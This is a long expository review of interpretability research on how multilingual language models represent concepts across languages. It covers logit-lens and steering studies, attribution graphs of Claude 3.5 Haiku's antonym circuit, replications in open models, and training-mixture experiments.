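Wu and colleagues returned to the logit lens to test ordinary text. They gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the lens's probabilities for the next Chinese word and its English translation. Until about layer 17, neither word had a probability above chance. From there until layer 31, the model's state was closer to the English word. The English stage therefore occurs in ordinary text as well as in word puzzles.

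In Baichuan-2 the pattern reversed. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese, and English took over only near the end. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes a similar result from Zhao and colleagues (2024), in which a Chinese version of Llama used mainly Chinese in its middle layers whatever the input language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese did. This comparison could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because the languages share many characters. Still, Llama's middle layers seem to be closer to English because of the training mixture, not because English suits concepts better.

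BLOOM had no leading language in its middle layers. The closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, so this result doesn't show that a balanced model uses neutral concepts. A year earlier, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM. The lack of a leading language may therefore reflect a failure of the lens. The similarity test is better evidence for a shared space in BLOOM, since it doesn't depend on the lens.

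Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in arithmetic and code. The states for "5+3" and "two plus six" were more alike than those for expressions with different values, although the two share no number. When Llama-3 was about to produce a numeral, the lens gave the numeral and its English word similar probabilities until about layer 25. Across 6,923 commas inside lists in Python code, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the word "and" over the next item, much as an English speaker would continue a list aloud.

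The team found that in LLaVA and Chameleon, which both accept images, photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions, although the models' training, unlike CLIP's, does not directly reward this. When LLaVA processed patches of plain colour, the English name of the colour was the closest token up to about 20% of the time in the middle layers. In SALMONN, a model that accepts sound, recordings were closer to their own labels, such as "duck quacking", than to others.

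These results are less informative about whether the shared space is English. The vocabulary has no image or sound tokens, so the lens can only show words, and the researchers therefore did not test whether English dominates in these cases.

### Changing the shared representation with English words

To test whether the models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues used English words to change the models' activations during the processing of other kinds of input. They first tried to make Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese text more positive or more negative. They took the difference between the model's activations for "Good" and "Bad", multiplied it by five and added it at layer 17. The English pair worked about as well as the equivalent pair in the language of the text.

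Steering Llama-2 with English words sometimes worked better than steering it with words in the output language. Its Spanish continuations had an average sentiment score of 0.144. Steering towards negative sentiment with Spanish words lowered the score only to 0.143, while steering with English words lowered it to 0.097.

In the other interventions, the team tried to change a specific answer. The table gives the best success rate they reached after varying the strength or layer of the change.

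| Input | Model | Intended effect | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 846 sums | Llama-2, Llama-3 | Continue "4=1+" with "2+1" instead of "3" | Over 90% |
| 159 lines of code | Llama-2 | Write "range(0, end)" instead of "range(end)" | 67% |
| 48 two-colour images | Chameleon | Report a new colour for one half only | Over 80% |

The sums are the most persuasive case. The team used the English words "two" and "three" to lower the next number by one, and the model then added "+1" to keep the sum correct, so the change had affected the calculation and not just the next token. The images had two colours to rule out the possibility that the English word simply made the model more likely to say that word. If it had, the answer for the untouched half should have changed as well.

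The researchers asked SALMONN whether the animal in a recording was a mammal. Adding the name of another animal shifted the probability of "yes" in the expected direction.

The interventions show that English words can influence how these models process Chinese, code, images and sounds, but not that the models normally represent those inputs as English. If "Good" and *bueno* both activate a language-neutral concept, a direction derived from either word should also affect how the model processes the other language.

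### Whether English vectors work better than others

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the representation is centred on English, at least for words that carry most of the meaning. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns, but no English words for *du* and *le*. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya-23-35B they rarely appeared for prepositions, articles and similar words.

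The share of words that passed through English also differed between models. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma-2-27b, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya, which Cohere built for 23 languages. The training mixture could explain much of this variation, but Schut and colleagues note that it does not explain the difference between Mixtral and Llama in French and German. They suggest that smaller models may share more of their representations between languages. The shares for other languages are less certain because some words, such as the Dutch *water*, are spelled the same in English, and the lens does not show which language they belong to.

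Their second argument, which does not depend on the lens, uses steering vectors for 72 words, such as "animal", built from sentences in five languages. They added these vectors while the models wrote and counted a success when the output stayed coherent and included the intended word in the right language. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. The researchers argue that vectors from all languages would work equally well if the concept space were neutral.

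This doesn't quite follow, because the models have processed much more English, so English sentences may give a less noisy estimate of a language-neutral direction. Vectors from Dutch or Mandarin would then be noisier estimates of the same direction. Comparing the English vectors with averages over several other languages would help separate the two explanations.

In the third experiment, the team took questions about capital cities in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed the model's states for the two versions in different proportions. The answers usually stayed correct while their language changed, which suggests that the two versions share a representation of the fact. The models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues took as further evidence of an English-centred space, but this could also be a bias in which language the models write in.

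### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, had already found a way to separate a concept from the output language. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. In their main example, one prompt asks Llama-2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts.

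| Layer of the copied activations | Likely answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The copied activations changed the language of the answer from layer 12, but changed the concept only from about layer 16. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept. When the researchers copied activations from the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt, the model produced the Chinese word for "book", so they could also change the concept without changing the language.

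However, Llama-2 might still have a separate version of "book" for each input language and translate between the versions. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input. If each activation is a neutral concept **c** plus a language part **l**ᵢ, then the average over *k* prompts is

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{l}_i$$

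and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle. In fact, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect, so the gain came from mixing languages. The same improvement appeared in five other models, from Aya-23-8B to Llama-2 70B. Llama-2 7B could also write definitions from the averaged activations that were at least about as good as those it wrote for the word itself.

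This is strong evidence against a separate version of each concept for every input language, but it does not rule out that the model converts words into English first. If it had already turned the German, Dutch and Russian words into the English "book", their average would also be "book", and the experiment would have given the same result. The concepts tested were also simple, and most were things that can be pictured. Dumas and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of the kind of word they did not test.

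The two sides are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Dumas and colleagues showed that a concept can be separate from the language of the prompt, and Schut and colleagues showed that English is especially effective for influencing the concept. Both findings would hold if the shared concept space were nearer to English, as Wendler and colleagues originally proposed. Schut and colleagues suggest two other ways to reconcile the results. A model may encode a language-neutral concept without using it when it writes, or choosing a single word may work differently from writing a whole sentence.

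### Different probes, different languages

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the language the middle layers appear to use depends partly on the measurement method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations. The first two were the ordinary logit lens and the tuned lens, which learns an adjustment for each layer so that its predictions match the model's final ones. The third doesn't use the vocabulary. It learns which region of the activation space each language usually occupies, then estimates which region a new activation belongs to.

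On open-ended questions in many languages, the ordinary lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model, the ordinary lens and the region method both gave English little probability in the late layers. In translation tasks that did not involve English, the lens also showed English most strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus.

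None of the three methods is neutral. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because training it to match a Chinese answer could hide an intermediate English stage. The region method divides its probability among a fixed set of languages, so it cannot identify a concept that belongs to none of them. It does show languages mixing in earlier layers than the lens suggests. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of the model's processing, and that none directly reveals an internal language.

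A result from an audio model fits a language-neutral shared space better than an English one. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) used only English recordings and prompts. Among about 864,000 readings from the middle layers, the most likely word was English in 52.6% of cases and Chinese in 38.5%. During one piece of music, the readings included the English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian words for "music". If the middle layers represented English words, English input should not produce Chinese readings. The paper's explanation is that the model represents a concept and the reading shows the nearest word.

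*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) mapped the layers at which changing a model's activations changes its output language. In one setting, patching towards English switched the output language in 76% of cases. The direction responsible was spread across many sparse autoencoder features, whereas 50 features accounted for more than 90% of the directions that separate closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian. If a model has a general tendency to write in English, this could explain why the mixed facts in Schut and colleagues' experiment usually came out in English, whatever language the concept was in.

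Some models also use English explicitly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that can call a translation tool and found that they often translate a task into English, plan in English and then answer. Removing the tool made the agents' choices agree less across languages, in proportion to how much each model had relied on it. This use of English is visible in the agents' actions, so it provides little evidence about the language of their activations.

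For grammar, there is less sign of an English template. English allows "any" in "I didn't see any birds" but not in "I saw any birds". Mandarin question words can have a similar meaning in some of the same contexts. *Mandarin Wh-Indefinites Follow Nonveridicality in Multilingual LLMs, Unlike English any* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment. The researchers found the direction that marks contexts where English allows "any" and removed it from every layer. This disrupted the English pattern, even in sentence types not used to find the direction. But only four models showed more disruption to the Mandarin pattern after negation than removing random directions caused. The result agrees with Schut and colleagues' observation that grammatical words seldom pass through English, even in models where most nouns seem to.

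## The opposite of small in three languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The patching experiments on Llama-2 changed the answer's concept and its language separately, but they copied the model's whole state at one token, so they could not identify the features that carried either one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for those features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the same unfinished sentence in English (*The opposite of "small" is "*), French (*Le contraire de "petit" est "*) and Chinese. Haiku completes each one with a word for "large" in the same language, such as *grand* in French.

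### How the team traced a prompt

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for Haiku's MLP layers. Its output doesn't exactly match that of the MLP layers, so for each prompt the team added error nodes that supply the difference. The error nodes are not interpretable, but together they show how much of the computation the features leave unexplained.

The transcoder does not replace the attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The team recorded how much each head attended to each token when Haiku processed the prompt, and held those amounts fixed. With attention fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier features. The direct influence of feature *i* on a later feature *j* is

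$$A_{i \to j} = a_i \sum_{s} \mathbf{d}_i^{(s)} \cdot J_s\,\mathbf{e}_j$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i*, **d**ᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ is the direction it writes at layer *s*, and **e**ⱼ is the direction that feature *j* reads. The matrix *J*ₛ describes how the fixed parts of the model carry information from where feature *i* writes at layer *s* to where feature *j* reads. If feature *i* has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of feature *j*, the influence is 0.6.

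In the attribution graph, each active feature is a node and each influence is an arrow. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which follows the same approach, keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the arrows that account for 95% of the arrows' total effect. A person then reads text that activates each remaining feature, labels the feature, and groups features with similar meanings and roles. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), says this takes a few hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

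The antonym prompts are one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample. A pattern in these three prompts therefore shows that Haiku can work this way, but not how often it does. A later review by Lindsey, Ameisen and others, including researchers from Google DeepMind, adds that the graphs often contain too many error nodes for anyone to follow the important steps.

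### From "small" to "large"

The three graphs have similar main parts. Haiku activates features for small size on the word "small", *petit* or its Chinese equivalent. It activates features for antonyms in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. These two groups help activate features that the team labelled "say large", which make words for "large" more likely in several languages.

A separate group of features represents the language of the text. Some respond, for example, to an opening quotation mark in French text, and others to the beginning of a document in Chinese. They activate further features that make words in the same language more likely. Together with the "say large" features, these produce *grand* in French and the corresponding word in Chinese.

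Haiku's vocabulary splits the French word *contraire* into several tokens, and the French graph shows early features combining them before the multilingual antonym features become active. The graph also contains a group of features that predict a word about size in general. The simpler diagrams omit this group because its effect was weaker.

Lindsey and colleagues support the claim that the main features do not depend on language by pointing out that these features fire on text in many languages. They also found that, of the 27 features in the groups they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

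The second figure is more relevant to causal use, because a feature can be active on the French prompt but influence the French answer too little to survive pruning. About three-quarters of the selected features pass a simple test of invariance, but only 37% of them seem to matter enough in all three languages. The true share with some influence may be higher, because a feature just below the pruning cut-off in one language would count as missing. The team chose these groups because their features looked multilingual, so neither figure estimates what proportion of all Haiku's features are shared across languages.

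The labels "small", "large" and "opposite" also match familiar human concepts unusually well, but the researchers chose a question that depends on exactly these concepts. They also found many early features that seemed to fire only on the words "small" and "hot" themselves, and set most of them aside to focus on the features that most influenced the answer.

### Swapping the relation, the word and the language

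To check the graphs, the team changed features in Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results. Each experiment replaced one part of the computation and left the others in place.

| Part changed | Location of the features | Replacement | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Middle layers, last token | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" |
| Word | Early layers, on "small" | Features for heat, from "hot" | The opposite of "hot" |
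| Output language | First few layers, last token | Features for another language | "Large" in that language |

The first two swaps used features from English prompts. To find the synonym features, for example, the team gave Haiku the prompt *A synonym of "small" is "* and looked for features at the same depth as the antonym features. In each of the three original prompts, they then set the antonym features to negative values and turned on the synonym features. Haiku produced a synonym in the language of the prompt, whether English, French or Chinese. The "say large" features became less active, while features earlier in the graph did not change.

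In the second experiment, the features for heat came from an English prompt with "hot" in place of "small". Haiku then gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the original question. The English features worked in all three languages, even though the French and Chinese prompts contained no English words.

These results go further than the work on Llama-2 by also separating the concept from the relation between question and answer. Haiku has different features for "opposite of" and "small", and it can combine the first with "hot" or the second with "synonym". A person answering the question does something similar, but also knows that "synonym" and "antonym" are opposites. The geometry of the features does not reflect this opposition. The directions that the synonym and antonym features read are all positively aligned with one another, and the directions they write are at most slightly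 opposed. Haiku seems to represent the two relations as similar but with different effects.

For the synonym swap, the team set the synonym features to six times their activation in the English synonym prompt, which they call an unnatural strength. The swap began to work at about four times the English-prompt level in all three languages. These similar thresholds are evidence for a shared mechanism, because French and Chinese would probably need higher activation than English if features taken from English fitted their computation poorly. But the swap did not work at normal strength, so the replaced features are probably only part of what makes Haiku produce an antonym.

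The tests are also not fully independent of the graphs. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the activations up to a chosen layer at values that follow from the change they had made, so direct effects on features before that layer have to agree with the graph. They acknowledge this and regard the model's answers as the most important evidence, because the procedure does not guarantee them. The paper presents the multilingual swaps as case studies of one sentence in three languages and does not give success rates for a larger set of words.

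### The step that the graphs could not show

The original graphs lack the connection between the antonym features and the "say large" features. An attention head selects which earlier tokens to read and copies information from them in some altered form. The antonym features seem to affect the selection by changing where certain heads attend, but the method cannot trace that effect because it holds attention fixed. The team drew the connection as a dotted line and called the case a kind of "counterexample" to their approach.

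The graph is missing the step that answers the question. It shows that Haiku had features for "small" and "opposite" and later had features for "large", but not how it got from one to the other. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that some heads turn a meaning into its opposite. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, an earlier forum post, had reported such heads in language models of various sizes and designs. They turn "hot" into "cold", for example, or "north" into "south".

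Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt four months later with a way to explain attention. A head gives each earlier token a score and attends more to tokens with higher scores. If **x**_q is the model's state at the current token, **x**_k is its state at the earlier one and *W* is a matrix of weights belonging to the head, the score is **x**_q · *W***x**_k. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which let them write each state as a sum of features. Leaving out the terms for bias and error, the score becomes

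$$\text{score}(q,k) \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x}_q)\, f_j(\mathbf{x}_k)\; \mathbf{d}_i \cdot W\mathbf{d}_j$$

Each term measures how much one feature at the current token and one feature at the earlier token together raise or lower the head's attention. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features matter most.

A limited set of attention heads mediated the change from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the current token and features for adjectives at the earlier token affected where these heads attended. When Kamath and colleagues turned down the "opposite" features, *grand* became much less likely, and Haiku began to predict *petit* or words with a similar meaning, such as *peu* ("little") and *faible* ("weak"). Turning down the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

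This fills much of the gap by linking the antonym features to the change in meaning through particular heads, but only for the French prompt. Nobody has reported whether the same heads produce the change in the English and Chinese versions, so the evidence for a shared circuit is weakest at its central step. The method also explains each attention score separately. A head divides its attention among all the earlier tokens, so a full explanation would have to include why the other tokens received little attention.

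### Overlap on translated paragraphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that the most important part of the computation also used language-independent features in other simple prompts they examined. To estimate how general this is, they collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each paragraph, they recorded every transcoder feature that fired anywhere in it.

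They then measured the overlap between two versions of a paragraph at each layer with intersection over union. If *A* is the set of features that fire on the English version and *B* is the set that fires on the French version, the measure is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator is the number of features that fire on both versions, and the denominator is the number that fire on at least one. Suppose 40 features fire on the English version, 50 fire on the French one, and 30 fire on both. Then 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 features fire on at least one version, so the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. The overlap would be 1 if the two sets were identical and 0 if they had no features in common.

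Some features fire on almost any text, so a value above zero means little by itself. The team therefore calculated the same measure for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If translations overlap more than unrelated paragraphs do, the extra overlap must come from something the translations share.

The features mostly depended on the language in the first and last layers, while translations had much more in common in the middle layers. This fits how Haiku processes the antonym prompts, going from particular words to shared features and back. It also agrees with the similarity tests on Llama and other models.

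The researchers repeated the test on a smaller model and found less overlap. The difference between the models was especially large when Chinese was paired with English or French. English and French share an alphabet and many words with similar spellings, which could help a weaker model connect them. Chinese has little such similarity to either, so a model that links it to English has to rely more on meaning. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

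Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these general representations are linked to a model's capabilities. With only two models, they cannot say whether size, training data or something else caused the increase. Each model also needs its own transcoder, and training choices such as the number of features could affect the overlap. A stronger test would compare several models of different sizes trained on the same data, with comparable transcoders.

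### What the overlap leaves out

A paragraph and its translation share a topic as well as individual concepts. For example, an English paragraph about a volcano and its Chinese translation might both activate features for geology, disasters and encyclopaedic writing, while an unrelated paragraph about tax law would activate none of them. Translations could therefore share more features than the baseline of unrelated paragraphs, even if Haiku had separate English and Chinese features for "lava", "crater" and "ash". CLIP's neurons also corresponded more closely to topics than to single concepts. A better control would be a second paragraph about volcanoes that makes different statements.

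Translations usually share dates, quantities and some proper names too, so a feature for the year 1980 would fire on both versions without linking any word to its translation. The measure also ignores where a feature fires, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could activate nearly the same set of features. It counts a very weak activation as much as a strong one, although the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations often did not fit its label.

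The overlap between two languages can be low even when they share many features, because one may activate more features than the other. Suppose an English paragraph activates 40 features and its Chinese translation activates the same 40 plus another 40. Every English feature is shared, but the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. A low value can therefore mean that the model uses extra features for one language rather than different features for each.

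Feature splitting is another reason the measure can be too low. A transcoder sometimes uses several features for something the model represents as one thing. If it learned separate English and French features for the same internal direction, the measure would show no overlap between them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe the amount of generalisation they find across prompts as a lower bound. This is reasonable when the transcoder has split a shared mechanism. But the overlap could be too high or too low as an estimate of shared concepts, because shared topics and names also raise it.

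Claude's translations may also be closer to the original wording than a human translator's. All three languages have a lot of text online, so the results may not apply to languages with much less.

The paper compares the shared features to a "universal mental language", and Anthropic writes of a "language of thought". The evidence supports the narrower claim that Haiku processes some concepts with the same features in three widely used languages. Anthropic also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. Shared features would help with this, but none of these experiments taught Haiku a new fact in one language and tested whether it could use that fact in another.

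### English as the default output

Even in the antonym prompts, the multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. Output in those languages depends more on additional features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

The English features for quotation marks have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the "say large" features. They work indirectly, by inhibiting features that would otherwise suppress the English word. One of these inhibited features makes words for "large" more likely in Romance languages such as French and less likely in other languages, especially English, so inhibiting it makes the English word more likely. English therefore seems to need less active selection, and the model has to override it to answer in another language.

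Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, with English as the default output. Wendler and colleagues proposed something similar for Llama-2. Stronger connections from shared features to English words could also explain their logit-lens results, but Lindsey's team did not test whether Llama's middle layers have such connections.

### Attempts to repeat the result in open models

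Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot check these graphs directly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a free version of the method for models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that several groups have since reproduced many of the original findings, though the mechanisms were often less striking because the models were smaller. They also published a graph of the French antonym prompt in Gemma-2-2B.

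In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) partly reproduced the separation of concept and language in Gemma-2-2B. They used the Spanish prompt *Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al* ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which the model normally completes with *baloncesto en la NBA*. The attribution graph contained one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to minus two times their original values during generation, the model continued the sentence in English with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

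The change of language agrees with the result from Haiku. The concept was preserved less accurately, because "basket" is not the usual English name for the sport and Jordan never played for the Celtics. The paper gives only one example of the altered text, so we can't tell how typical these errors are.

When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish group of features, the model wrote in English, even though they had not added any features for English. Their published graph labels this group "Spanish / non-English text", so some of its features may respond to any language other than English. Either way, the result suggests that English is the default in Gemma as well.

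In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym experiment on a larger scale and without a transcoder. They traced the influence of ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their 54 prompts asked for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

Researchers scored how well each neuron separated prompts that shared a word, a language or an attribute, such as temperature, from the other prompts. A neuron scores 1 if it is more active on every prompt in the group than on any other prompt, 0 if it is less active on all of them, and 0.5 on average if it does no better than chance. Neurons that scored above 0.9 or below 0.1 counted as strong encoders. Hundreds strongly encoded language, and tens encoded the word or the attribute. One neuron in layer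 16 distinguished "hot" regardless of language, and another in layer 14 distinguished temperature. Neurons for particular words were in the early and middle layers, and those for attributes were only in the middle layers. Language neurons occurred throughout and were most common near the end.

This supports the result in Haiku, because the shared features cannot be a product of the transcoder if ordinary neurons show the same pattern. It also complicates the usual reason for training transcoders and sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of grammar. They argue that neurons had seemed less useful because earlier studies measured the output of an MLP layer, where the activity of all its neurons is already mixed, instead of the neurons themselves.

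A few of the many neurons could achieve these scores by chance, because there are only nine prompts for each word and six for each language. A neuron can also separate a group for the wrong reason. One of the highest-ranked neurons for English responds to the word "Answer", which is part of the English prompt, so it may detect that word rather than the language.

Llama also differed from Haiku. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the antonym relation across all the prompts, although in another of their tests a neuron for state capitals was active on every prompt. They also found no neuron that controls the output language by itself. Haiku's antonym and language features came in groups as well, so the two models may differ only in degree. In Llama, the relation "opposite of" might be spread over many neurons, or it might depend mostly on attention heads, which their search for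 MLP neurons did not cover.

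## Controlled tests with training mixtures, grammar and scripts

Lindsey and colleagues found more overlap between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, but they could not tell whether size or training data was the cause. Because commercial developers do not let outsiders vary the training data, some researchers have trained small models on chosen mixtures of languages. Others have given open models matched texts that differ only in language or script.

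### Five languages with more or less English

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained nine language models. Eight learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model on web pages and a smaller 4-layer model on simple stories. The ninth model, also GPT-2-style, learned from equal amounts of the four other languages and no English.

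When English made up 90% of the training text, each of the other four languages supplied 2.5%, or about 89 million of the larger model's 3.55 billion training tokens. The team built the token vocabulary from equal amounts of all five languages so that it would not favour English. They also trained the cross-layer transcoders on balanced text, since transcoders trained mostly on English would learn more features for English.

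To measure how multilingual a feature is, they counted the short test sequences in each language on which it fired. If *A*ₗ is the count for language *l*, that language's share of the feature's activity is *p*ₗ = *A*ₗ / Σ*A*, and the multilingual score is the normalized entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \ln p_l$$

The score is 1 if the feature fires equally often in all five languages and 0 if it fires in only one. Suppose the shares are 40%, 30%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The five terms of the sum have sizes of about 0.367, 0.361, 0.322, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to 1.35. Dividing by ln 5 (about 1.609) gives a score of 0.84. A feature that fires equally often in two languages and never in the others scores 0.43.

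A feature can score high without representing the same meaning in each language. A feature for punctuation or numerals could score close to 1 without representing anything that needs translation. Another could fire for "dog" in English and for an unrelated word in French. Harrasse and colleagues found a version of this problem in the first layer, where most features correspond to a single token. Some of these features looked multilingual over a large sample of text because they also fired on unrelated tokens.

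For this reason, the team based its main results on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most. This removes many accidental matches but ignores the weaker activations that Huben worried about in the Golden Gate Bridge case. The team also weighted each feature by how often it fires before averaging over a layer, so features for common punctuation affect the average more than features for rare concepts.

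### Shared features in the middle and language features at the end

In all the 12-layer models, the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. The model trained without English had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar curve, apart from a jump in the last layer that the researchers attributed to the transcoder. In the 4-layer models, all the layers had similar scores.

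In attribution graphs of a model continuing "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of multilingual features in every language tested. When the model continued "It was a piece", where the next word is a preposition, it used mostly features for English. This fits Schut and colleagues' results for grammatical words. The graphs are selected examples, and people grouped the features by hand.

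A small set of features in the late layers helps select the output language. The researchers counted a feature as a language feature if it fired on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the sequences that activated it were in one language. A few of these fire on more than half of the tokens in their language. When the researchers turned off the late features for one language and added those for another, the equivalent word in the second language rose sharply in the model's ranking. To move it to first place, they usually had to change other features or search for the right strength. The dominant language had fewer of these features, which fits the idea that English is Haiku's default output.

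Harrasse and colleagues report that 77% to 84% of the other languages' features were also English features, but these figures cannot be right as described. Under their definition, a feature can belong to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences come from each, so the overlap should be close to zero.

Even the balanced model did worse in Arabic than in the other languages, partly because of how Arabic words are split into tokens. Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53, and 89% of the Arabic tokens had no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. The Arabic for "the radar", for example, was split into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first layers, up to about layer 3, had to reassemble such words before the model could process their meaning.

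The training mixture also affected whether languages shared features. The team asked each model for the opposite of "men" in several languages. In the model trained on 90% English data, the Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in most of the other languages' graphs. The group appeared in the Arabic graph once the English share fell to 50%. Adding the missing group to the 90% model's activations produced the right answer in Arabic, although the researchers tried a range of strengths and also suppressed features that simply copied "men". A feature that several languages share may therefore stay inactive in a language the model knows less well.

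### Whether the architecture causes the sharing

Experiments by Harrasse and colleagues support the conclusion that a model of this kind can develop multilingual middle layers without English and without a dominant language. The English stage suggested by the logit-lens results on Llama-2 is therefore not a necessary part of multilingual processing. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared middle layers a "fundamental architectural property", which is a broader claim than their experiments support.

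The team trained only transformers of the GPT-2 type, so their experiments cannot show that the architecture is responsible. The models' architectures differed only in depth. The 4-layer models were also smaller and learned from different text, so any of these differences could explain their flat curves. The team compared the model without English only with the one trained on 20% English, which is also balanced, and did not test how much the results vary between repeated training runs.

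The languages themselves could also cause the sharing. They describe the same world and share many numerals and names, and three of the five use the same alphabet. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) lists language relatedness, word order and shared structure as possible explanations alongside model capacity, and notes that these are hard to separate in natural languages.

To get around this problem, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) had already made a copy of English by giving every token a second identity number, in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*. The model processed some texts with the original numbers and others with the copies, with no indication that the two versions of a word were related. The two "languages" had identical grammar and meaning but no tokens in common. If the architecture were enough to connect them, the model should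 have done so whatever the mixture of the two.

The table compares models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The last column is for a model trained on the same amount of that language and nothing else.

| Training mixture | Similarity of matching tokens | Perplexity on the copy | Perplexity when trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions, 50% each | 0.02 | 26.1 | 25.3 |
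| 90% original, 10% copy | 0.28 | 32.8 | 48.4 |
| Ten versions, 10% each | Not reported | 35.7 | 48.4 |

In the balanced pair, the embeddings of matching tokens had almost no similarity, and the second language made the model slightly worse at the first. When one language dominated the training data, the embeddings became more alike and the rarer language benefited considerably. All these models had the same architecture, so it alone did not determine whether the languages shared anything.

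Ten balanced versions also helped one another. Schäfer and colleagues thought this might be because a model has too little capacity to treat so many languages separately. This could explain why the models trained on balanced mixtures of four and five natural languages developed shared features, while the model trained on a balanced pair of copies did not. Another possible explanation is that natural languages share numerals and word pieces.

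However, the benefit of a dominant language may not extend to natural languages. When Schäfer and colleagues trained models on English and French, the rarer language again gained from the more common one, but the internal representations were no more alike in the unbalanced models than in the balanced ones. The gain shrank or disappeared with longer training. Merging the word pieces that both languages use helped, lowering the perplexity of French from 31.9 to 29.0 when French made up 10% of the training text.

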